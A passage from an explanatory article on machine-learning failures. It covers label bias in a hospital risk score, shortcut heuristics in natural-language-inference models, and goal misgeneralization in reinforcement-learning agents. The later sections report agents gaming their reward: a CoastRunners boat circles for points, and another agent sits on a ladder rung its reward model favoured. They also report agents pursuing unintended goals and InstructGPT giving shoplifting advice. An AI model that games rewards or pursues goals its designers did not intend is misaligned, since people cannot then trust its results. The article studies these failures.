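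Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, found more direct evidence against the other explanations. They used the synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect privacy, and trained a model to predict cost without race as an input. Among patients scored at the 55th percentile, White patients cost more than Black patients. Adding race as an input removed this difference but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The model now predicted cost better but need worse, which is hard to explain if cost was the right label and the model had merely failed to learn it.

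### Changing only the label

In the decisive experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of their data, without information on race, and tested it on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

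| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. All three models were trained on the same patients and inputs, so a shortage of Black patients in the data can't explain the difference by itself.

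A higher share of Black patients is an improvement only if the model also finds sicker people. It did, as the selected patients' share of all chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%. They accounted for less of the total cost, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. But they accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost, which such a programme could hope to reduce, as the patients chosen by the total-cost model.

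The commercial developers trained their model on national data, while the total-cost model was trained on local data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the total-cost model's highest-risk group, compared with 17.7% under the commercial score. If the commercial score's fault had been poor coverage of this hospital's patients, training on local data should have raised that share. The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from different samples, but it doesn't support the idea that more relevant data would have closed the gap.

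A better-known figure from the same study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, came from a simulation, not from retraining. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swaps used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which no model could know in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures how far the score was from treating equally sick patients equally, while a model trained on a different label reached 26.7%.

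Doctors' judgment made little difference to the share of Black patients among those who enrolled in the programme, which was 19.2%. Choosing the same number of patients at random from each score band would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

### The manufacturer's data

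Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, leaving the patients, inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

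This supports the diagnosis because, again, only the label changed. But the test was partly circular because the researchers measured the remaining bias using chronic illnesses. According to *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by NIHCM, which funded the study, the new model included a prediction of the number of chronic illnesses, so some improvement was to be expected. Blood tests would have been a more independent check.

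### Why removing an input can also help

Past spending was one of the model's inputs and might seem to be a shortcut. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* used the synthetic data to test the effect of removing it. The paper compared a model that predicted future cost from 150 inputs with a smaller one that predicted the same label from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. For every programme size tested, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and more of the patients it selected were Black.

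Past spending continued to predict the label, so the first model had not relied on a spurious correlation, though an engineer who knew only this result could easily conclude that it had. If two patients have the same recorded illnesses, the one with higher past spending may just have better access to care, and will probably cost more again without being any sicker. Past spending is then useful for predicting cost but misleading about need.

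The study proves a general version of this for models whose predictions are linear in the extra input. Leaving out that input reduces the average squared error on the true outcome if, among cases that are alike on the other inputs, it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more information generally helps. An improvement after removing an input can therefore indicate either a proxy objective or a shortcut.

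### Diagnoses as labels

The chronic-condition label also has a weakness: it counts a condition only if someone diagnosed and recorded it. *Validity and Predictors of Medical Claims Coding* examined almost a million patients whose height and weight indicated obesity. Those whose insurance claims included the diagnosis had more contact with health care and more additional illnesses than those whose claims did not. A count of diagnoses may therefore partly measure access to care, as cost does.

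Diagnoses can be missing even under universal health care. *Unveiling the hidden burden* cites estimates that about 30% of hypertension and diabetes cases in England go undetected, and warns that funding formulas based on diagnoses may underfund groups who are less likely to be diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) attributes missing diagnoses to poor care and barriers to access. Both also reduce spending on Black patients, so training the score to predict diagnoses instead of cost may remove only part of the distortion. Blood tests in the original study showed the same gap in health, which is reassuring, but a hospital has results only for patients whose doctors ordered a test.

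Cost and diagnosis are nevertheless faulty labels for different reasons. Cost is the wrong label because the quantity that matters is need. A reward model's score is also the wrong label when the goal is to give people what they want from a chatbot. Diagnosis is the right label measured badly, since the records contain errors such as diabetes that no doctor has noticed. An early summary of the research, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), places the fault in the choice of label, which would remain a problem even if the insurers' cost figures were completely accurate.

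*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that are impossible to observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are measurable in principle but hard to collect data on, such as detailed health needs. Even a perfect record of illness might not be quite the right label for the care programme, because hospitals want to enrol the patients it would help most, and they only assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs.

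### Correcting a badly measured label

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* shows how missing diagnoses distort a prediction. It cites an estimate that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of each group had diabetes, a model that predicted diagnoses perfectly would put the risk at 7.1% for uninsured people and 8.4% for insured people. It would underestimate both risks and wrongly rank uninsured people as healthier.

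The proposed correction treats the severity of a person's diabetes, u, as a hidden quantity. A person has diabetes if u ≥ 0, but gets a diagnosis only if

u − t − e ≥ 0

where t is an extra threshold that depends on insurance, and e is a small positive term for personal differences, such as how readily someone visits a doctor. The threshold is higher for uninsured people, who need more severe symptoms before anyone diagnoses them. In a national survey that had also measured participants' blood sugar, the corrected predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the true disease status. However, diagnosis records can't reveal the value of t. The researchers had to set it using outside estimates of undiagnosed diabetes, so the method works only where someone has already measured what the records miss.

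Uneven testing causes a similar error over time, because doctors more often test people they consider high-risk and so find their illnesses sooner. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) models each patient's disease as a hidden sequence of stages that tests occasionally reveal. In simulated data, a standard model predicted too few cases in the underdiagnosed group, where the true number was 1.34 times the prediction. The correction brought this ratio to 1.02. The corrected model still predicted better than the standard one when the simulated data violated some of the method's assumptions.

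Measuring the disease directly avoids such assumptions. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory results. Each model flagged 10% of participants for testing. Among non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, the share flagged rose from 32% with training on diagnoses to 89% with training on laboratory results, while the share among white participants did not change.

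Most of this gain came from testing more non-white people. The second model chose 74% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, compared with 26% for the first, and about 3% of those chosen by either model had diabetes. Testing that group at random would have found diabetes in 2.6%. The measured label thus corrected the estimate of the group's risk, since undiagnosed diabetes was almost four times as common among non-white participants as among white ones, but it hardly improved the choice of individuals within the group.

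### Detecting a bad label

Each of these corrections depends on a better measurement or on knowledge of what the records miss. Mhasawade and colleagues likewise needed an unbiased proxy to identify a biased one, and treated chronic conditions as unbiased for this purpose. They leave open how to identify a biased label without such a comparison.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels using a small sample. For each group of patients, it trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. AEquity uses the rate at which the network's errors fall as the sample grows to estimate how many examples are needed to learn that group's data. It compares the estimates for Black and White patients under each candidate label and recommends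 the label with the smallest difference.

The researchers applied AEquity to 1,024 patients from the care-programme data, half of them Black. Among patients at high risk of large total costs, one racial group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. Among those at high risk of chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. AEquity therefore recommended chronic conditions as the label, which had also raised the share of Black patients most in the original experiment.

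But a small difference shows only that the selected patients in the two groups are about equally hard to model, not that the label measures their need. In a national health survey, the method ranked death within five years above death within one year as a label, because the groups differed less. The two labels measure different outcomes, rather than one outcome more or less accurately, so which one to predict depends on what the model is for. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that if AEquity finds distorted labels, experts still have to supply better ones. They did not test for label bias in their chest X-rays because they lacked more reliable diagnoses to compare with the existing labels.

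## Language models that inferred meaning from shared words

The cost score failed because its labels recorded the wrong quantity. Here the labels were mostly right, and researchers disagree about whether the training data lacked certain kinds of sentence or the model had learned a shortcut. The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Two dogs are running in the park" implies "Animals are outdoors" (called entailment), contradicts "The park is empty", and is neutral about "The dogs are brothers".

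The usual training set is MNLI, called MultiNLI in the section on planted faults, which has 392,702 sentence pairs for training. Crowdworkers read each premise and wrote hypotheses to fit the required answers. Reusing the premise's words is an easy way to write a sentence that follows from it, so shared words predict entailment in MNLI. BERT, a Google language model first trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text, scored 84% on MNLI's test pairs after fine-tuning on the training pairs.

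### Three rules that usually work

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models like this one used three invalid rules, which they called heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise implies any sentence built from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it implies any unbroken run of its words, and under the constituent heuristic, any complete clause or phrase inside it. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. Each heuristic gives the right answer for half of the pairs designed to test it and the wrong answer for the other half. The only possible answers are that the premise implies the second sentence or that it doesn't, so guessing would score 50%.

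| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT when the heuristic is right | BERT when it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

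Three older models scored 11% or less on all the misleading cases. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both kinds of pairs. They were right on 75% of the pairs where the second sentence followed from the first and 77% of those where it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97%. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the models' errors, because McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the test required.

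The training data favored these rules. MNLI has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit those pairs with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation. That leaves 128 pairs that clearly count against the heuristic. MNLI had both a misleading correlation and a shortage of the cases that would have corrected it.

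### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) distinguished two reasons why a shortage of counterexamples could matter. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, BERT had never learned the grammar that HANS requires. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT had learned the grammar in pretraining but had not learned from MNLI that the task called for it. The same distinction between lacking knowledge and not using it arises when chatbots answer factual questions.

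The hypotheses predict different results when researchers add a few examples of one grammatical construction to the training set. If BERT already represents the relevant grammar, a few examples should be enough to make it use that grammar, and accuracy should rise on other constructions too. If it doesn't, it will need many examples, and training on one construction should improve accuracy on the others very little.

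Min and colleagues swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI. For example, they changed "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" to "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the second as not following from the first. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT on the combined data 15 times for each number of pairs. The table gives average accuracy on HANS pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer. Its examples follow the HANS templates.

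| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | No pairs added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The lawyer saw the actor. | The actor saw the lawyer. | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctor. | The doctor saw the manager. | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | The actor called the banker who the tourist saw. | The banker called the tourist. | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
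| Conjunction | The doctor saw the judge and the tourist. | The judge saw the tourist. | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | The senator was helped by the manager. | The senator helped the manager. | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All subsequence cases | The manager near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent cases | Unless the senator ran, the judge left. | The senator ran. | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

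The first five rows are the lexical overlap cases, on which average accuracy rose from 28% to 73%. The 28% is an average over 100 trained copies of BERT, so it differs from the 16% that McCoy and colleagues measured on one copy. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. The 405 pairs were about 0.1% of the training set, yet they improved accuracy on three constructions that they did not contain. Min and colleagues took this as support for the Missed Connection Hypothesis. Transfer did not extend to passives and was weak for most subsequence and constituent cases. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may actually lack knowledge of the passive.

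Some of the improvement came from answering "no" (does not follow) more often. That was the correct answer for every added pair, and accuracy on HANS pairs where the hypothesis does follow fell from 96% to 77% for lexical overlap. The model trained with 1,215 added pairs was hardly better at telling misleading subsequence pairs from valid ones. It answered "no" to 23% of the misleading pairs, up from 5%, but also to 15% of the valid ones, up from 1%. It improved a lot on prepositional phrases, where it answered "no" to 89% of the misleading pairs, up from 41%, and to 14% of the valid ones, up from almost none.

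### A simpler rule that fits the same results

BERT could also have learned a new shortcut from the swapped pairs, answering "no" if a noun moves to the other side of the verb. In the first four rows of the table, the noun that starts the hypothesis came after the verb in the premise, so this rule gives the right answer. In the passive example neither noun changes sides, so the rule gives the wrong answer. If BERT learned this rule, it should also do worse on valid pairs in which a noun does change sides, such as "The author was supported by the tourist" and "The tourist supported the author". Accuracy on valid passives fell from 100% to 67%, and on the other valid construction of this kind from 98% to 76%. It fell less, by 10 to 17 points, on the three valid overlap constructions in which the nouns do not change sides.

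The rule doesn't explain why BERT also improved from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where no noun changes sides. But the results on passives may reflect a cue about word position that BERT learned from the added pairs, in which case they are weak evidence about whether it understands the passive.

Other results also indicate that poor transfer doesn't prove a lack of knowledge. Min and colleagues list scores for earlier methods that change how BERT trains on MNLI without adding sentences. One, by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, gives more weight to training examples that are difficult to learn. On misleading pairs, BERT trained this way scored 82% for overlap, 41% for subsequences and 61% for constituents, while still getting 77%, 91% and 93% of the valid pairs right. If BERT had lacked the grammar for the constituent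 cases, and MNLI had lacked examples to teach it, giving more weight to existing examples should not have helped this much.

A newer method works similarly but finds the cues automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT got 10% of the misleading overlap cases right with ordinary training and 54% with training that discounted the discovered cues. Accuracy on MNLI fell by less than one point. The 54% is an average of three training runs with a large standard deviation of 19 points. Even so, the results of both methods suggest that MNLI's few counterexamples contained useful information that ordinary training made little use of, as in the linear task where Puli and colleagues changed only the loss. The failure on HANS therefore came from a shortcut, and the shortage of counterexamples made it worse.

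### Inoculation by fine-tuning

HANS is one of many challenge sets, which are tests written to expose a suspected weakness. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a general procedure for finding out why a model fails a challenge set in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They train the model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the original test and the challenge set. Then they fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, stopping when accuracy on the original development data no longer improves, and measure both accuracies again on examples they have set aside.

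The paper distinguishes three outcomes. If the gap between the original and challenge test scores closes, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably can't handle the challenge. If accuracy on the original test falls, the challenge examples conflict with the original data, perhaps because the answers occur in different proportions or because one set contains cues that the other lacks.

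Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to five "stress tests" for natural language inference, using ESIM and the decomposable attention model, two of the older models that had failed HANS. They also applied it to Adversarial SQuAD, using two reading-comprehension models. In that test, a model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph that may end with a misleading sentence.

| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Effect of fine-tuning | Outcome |
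|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap | Gap closes |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap | Gap closes |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change | Nothing changes |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | Nothing changes |
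| Numerical reasoning | Sentences that compare quantities | 100 examples closed ESIM's gap, but original accuracy fell | Original skill declines |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading final sentence | 400 examples closed over 60% of one model's gap, but original accuracy fell | Original skill declines |

ESIM could hardly have learned arithmetic from 100 examples, but it didn't need arithmetic to do well on the numerical test. Liu and colleagues found that three rules solve 82% of the test's 7,596 pairs. The rules label a pair "contradiction" if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", "neutral" if the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, and "entailment" if only the premise does. Fine-tuning may have taught the model these rules, which would be useless or harmful on ordinary sentences.

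Accuracy on the original test can also fall because of the mix of answers in the added examples. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) studied a model that decides whether a sentence follows from a table, such as a list of facts about a music album. They altered details in the sentences, such as changing an album's length from 46 to 56 minutes, and fine-tuned the model on 100 of the altered sentences. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% on sentences whose right answer had changed but fell from 74.9% to 67.4% on the original test. The researchers took this to mean that the model depended on quirks of the original data.

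However, none of the altered sentences had the answer "neutral". On a sample of original sentences that were entailed or contradicted, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%. Most of the overall fall must therefore have come from neutral sentences, perhaps because the model had learned to give that answer less often. Liu and colleagues warn that inoculation is uninformative when one answer dominates the added examples, and leaving one answer out seems to cause a similar problem. When Gupta and colleagues altered the tables instead, in a second experiment, accuracy on entailed and contradicted originals fell by 6 points, which a shortage of neutral examples doesn't explain.

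### What a closed gap can hide

Even the first outcome is ambiguous. A model trained on 100 hypotheses ending in "and true is true" may learn to ignore those four words, and its score will then recover whether or not it still relies on shared words elsewhere. Researchers also can't tell from the recovered score whether a coverage gap or a shortcut caused the errors, because new examples can fix either one, as the mixed sample of new patients did in the pneumonia example.

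When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, but BERT might have memorised the 30 templates. They therefore ran five more experiments, each leaving six templates out of the added pairs and testing the model on those six. Together, these experiments covered all 15 misleading constructions. BERT scored at least 84% on seven of them and no more than 57% on the other eight.

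Some of the high scores are also less convincing than they look. In one experiment, the researchers left both misleading pairs with clauses like "Unless the senators ran" and valid pairs with clauses like "Because the banker ran" out of the training data. BERT got 100% of the "unless" pairs right but only 3% of the "because" pairs, because it answered "no" to nearly all of them, whatever the conjunction meant. A test on held-out constructions therefore needs both pairs where the right answer is "yes" and pairs where it is "no".

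BERT got none of the misleading passives right when the added pairs included only valid ones, and none of the valid passives right when the added pairs included only misleading ones. The model seems to have associated the passive construction itself with one answer. If researchers had tested only the kind of passive they had added, the new pairs would have appeared to fix the problem.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another research group's sentences comparing two things, a construction absent from HANS. Adding the HANS-like pairs raised accuracy on short misleading comparisons from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. The gain on short comparisons is good evidence that BERT learned something beyond the templates. The smaller gain on long ones suggests that what it learned depended partly on sentence length, since most HANS sentences are short.

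Liu and colleagues suspected that their models had learned to ignore the last sentence of Adversarial SQuAD paragraphs. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this with another small language model. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered where Super Bowl 50 took place, but it answered "Chicago" when the paragraph ended with "Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago". They fine-tuned it on 700 random examples from Adversarial SQuAD. By their count, about 40% of the paragraphs in that dataset end with a misleading sentence. They then also tested the model on a version with the sentences in each paragraph shuffled, so that a misleading one could be anywhere.

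The share of exactly correct answers rose from 63.6% to 74.6% on the unshuffled paragraphs but only from 61.6% to 67.0% on the shuffled ones, so about half the gain disappeared when position was no longer a reliable clue. The remaining half may overstate what the model learned about reading, because Chen and Tanrikulu describe no split between the questions they used for fine-tuning and those they used for testing, and shuffling a paragraph doesn't change the answer to its question.

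### How newer models do

Large language models can do these tasks from written instructions, without fine-tuning on MNLI, but early ones still tended to answer "entailment" when sentences shared words. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro scored 76.2% on ordinary pairs but 47.2% on pairs where the constituent heuristic misleads. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82% on the whole of HANS. Fine-tuned BERT scored 52% and answered "entailment" to 95% of the pairs. GPT-4o's result is a clear improvement, but an overall score can't show whether its remaining errors follow the heuristics.

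Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted words that a reader would need, such as all the nouns, and measured how much of each model's skill remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

GPT-4o, for example, scored 81.5% on intact MNLI pairs and about 61% without nouns. Chance is 33%, so R is about 56%. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and all the language models that answered without reasoning first, R was 36% to 72% on MNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI. ANLI's writers had tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was the exception, with an R of 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

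The models might have done well on MNLI because they had seen its pairs before, or because cues survived the deletion. To test these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new pairs based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later. In total, 168 pairs imitated MNLI, and 148 followed instructions that ruled out known cues, such as using negation to write a contradiction. People checked the answers. The table shows the range of R across models.

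| New pairs | Nouns deleted | Everything except nouns and verbs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI style | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without known cues | 37–57% | 62–74% |

No model could have memorised these pairs, yet all eight kept more of their skill on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others when the nouns were removed. When the researchers deleted words like "not" and "never", which carry many of the cues, the seven models tested kept more of their skill on the other pairs. Both results suggest that the models used shortcuts. The two kinds of pair also differed in other ways, such as the longer hypotheses in the pairs without cues, but length alone wouldn't obviously explain the reversal.

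These models can use the cues but don't need them, since they scored 93% to 98% on intact pairs without known cues. Deleting the nouns removes most of the evidence, and a person forced to answer might also guess from a word like "never". The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often the models rely on such cues when they can read the whole sentence. Testing that requires intact sentences in which the cue suggests the wrong answer, as in HANS.

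### Sentence structure as a cue to subject

Large models can also use the form of an instruction as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models link sentence patterns with subject areas. They defined a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples that stated facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, and the wording was neutral. For example, a sentence linking a city to its country didn't mention location.

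The researchers kept the fact but replaced the pattern with one from another subject. Accuracy fell from 93% to 42% in the smallest model and from 94% to 40% in the largest. Because the fact stayed the same, this intervention shows that the models had come to depend on the pattern. When key words were replaced with their opposites but the familiar pattern was kept, accuracy was still 90% to 93%.

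In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". This was not typical of the controlled experiment, where accuracy on nonsense sentences with the familiar pattern was only 13% to 24%. To answer correctly, the models usually needed a fluent sentence as well as the familiar pattern.

The training data never presented a fact from one subject in a sentence pattern used for another, so the problem was a coverage gap as well as a shortcut. The same is true when a scanner tag matches the disease in every patient. Shaib and colleagues therefore recommend training data with more varied sentence patterns within each subject. They did not test this remedy by retraining the models on such data.

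Shaib and colleagues looked for the same link in models they had not trained. They asked each model whether a message was positive or negative, replacing some words of the instruction with synonyms. OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85% with familiar patterns to 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 33%. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative because they don't know whether either model was trained on these instructions.

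The way they sorted the patterns is a bigger problem. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. An instruction that confused a model for any reason would therefore count as unfamiliar, and would probably confuse it again with a few words replaced by synonyms. Some fall in accuracy was likely even if the models had learned no link between sentence structure and subject. Sorting the patterns by how often they occur in the training data for each subject would avoid this problem, at least for OLMo-2, whose training data are public.

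## A game agent that ignored the coin it was trained to reach

The models described so far gave answers, but others learn by trial and error to act, for example by playing a video game or controlling a robot. In this training, called reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function that gives points for certain events, and an algorithm adjusts the model (the agent) so that it collects more points. An agent can also learn a shortcut, and it may then become skilled at doing the wrong thing.

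Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the game, and nothing else earns points. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too varied for it to succeed by memorising a few routes. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places instead, the agent generally ran and jumped past it to the end of the level.

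### Three explanations for the missed coin

The agent might have lost its skill in the new levels, which would be a capability failure. The reward might have been a proxy objective. Or the error might be goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles all the way to the end, which rules out a general loss of skill. In a talk about the paper, Langosco and colleagues described a real capability failure in the same game, when they changed the contrast of the images the agent received.

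The scoring rules out a wrong reward as the cause. The agent got points only for touching the coin, wherever it lay, so it got none for running past it, as the designers intended. Retraining supports the same conclusion. When the researchers trained new agents with the same reward but put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the levels, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin. If the reward had been wrong, these levels would not have helped, just as more examples would not have helped the pneumonia model trained on prescriptions.

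Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and added an intervention test in which they made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had apparently been collecting moved coins only by bumping into them on its way to the end of the level. The coin had slightly more influence on the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent unable to see it would have.

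This could still be a capability failure, because an agent that has only seen coins beside a wall may not recognise one elsewhere. The agents trained with some randomly placed coins show that the skill is easy to learn, but they saw such coins from the start of training. Briefly fine-tuning the original agent on moved coins would better test whether it already had most of the skill.

### Two definitions

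Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case in which an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path through the environment, τ. In one, the path comes from pursuing some goal R. In the other, it comes from a "device" d, a fixed rule that links observations to actions without any goal. Each explanation averages over many possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

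p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × p(d)

An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average. The researchers tested this formula on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that went straight to the goal's old location, and a 7% probability for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the test shows only that the formula can separate clear cases. The formula is too hard to compute for large environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun is based on the agent's behaviour.

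Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any learning system, including language models that answer questions. But it is stricter about capability, since the model must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. A "goal" is any task that the behaviour accomplishes well, so the model doesn't need to represent the goal internally.

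"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" uses as its main example an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with every game. The agent gains points for visiting the right next sphere and loses points for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, a capability failure that hurt its score much less.

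The agent could see its past rewards, which were enough to show that following the partner was losing points. But the partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had not been taught to check whether it was right. Researchers found this failure in an agent trained to learn from others, whereas the CoinRun failure was designed.

### Scoring the behaviour by the training reward

A wrong reward and goal misgeneralization can both produce skilful behaviour that nobody wanted. An engineer can tell them apart by scoring the behaviour in the new setting with the reward function used in training. If the agent is still skilful but scores low, its goal has misgeneralized, whereas a high score with a bad result means the reward was wrong. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote.

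| Cause | Skill in the new setting | Score by the training reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Lost | Low | CoinRun with altered contrast |
| Wrong reward | Intact | High | CoastRunners |
| Goal misgeneralization | Intact | Low | CoinRun with moved coins |

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that OpenAI used to test reinforcement learning. Players are supposed to finish the race ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average. The agent did very well on the reward it was trained on, so the error came from the reward. Training on more courses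 with the same reward would still have reinforced circling wherever it earned more points than finishing.

The test works only with the reward that the agent was trained on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that played Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which it had to climb past a ladder to reach a key. Its reward came from a second model, which had learned to score the agent's progress. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The second model rewarded it for being on the top rung, so the agent was doing well by the measure used in training. If researchers used the game's own points instead, the case would look like CoinRun, because the agent climbed competently but scored badly.

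Sometimes nobody knows what reward a model's behavior would have received in training. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the raters would have marked this answer down, the model's goal had misgeneralized, perhaps because most of its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, and one of the model's developers guessed that some raters would have preferred the harmful answer and others would not. Shah and colleagues therefore did not decide whether the model's goal had misgeneralized.

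A low score also doesn't prove that the reward was right, because an agent can have both faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalize badly from it.

### Robots that seemed to succeed

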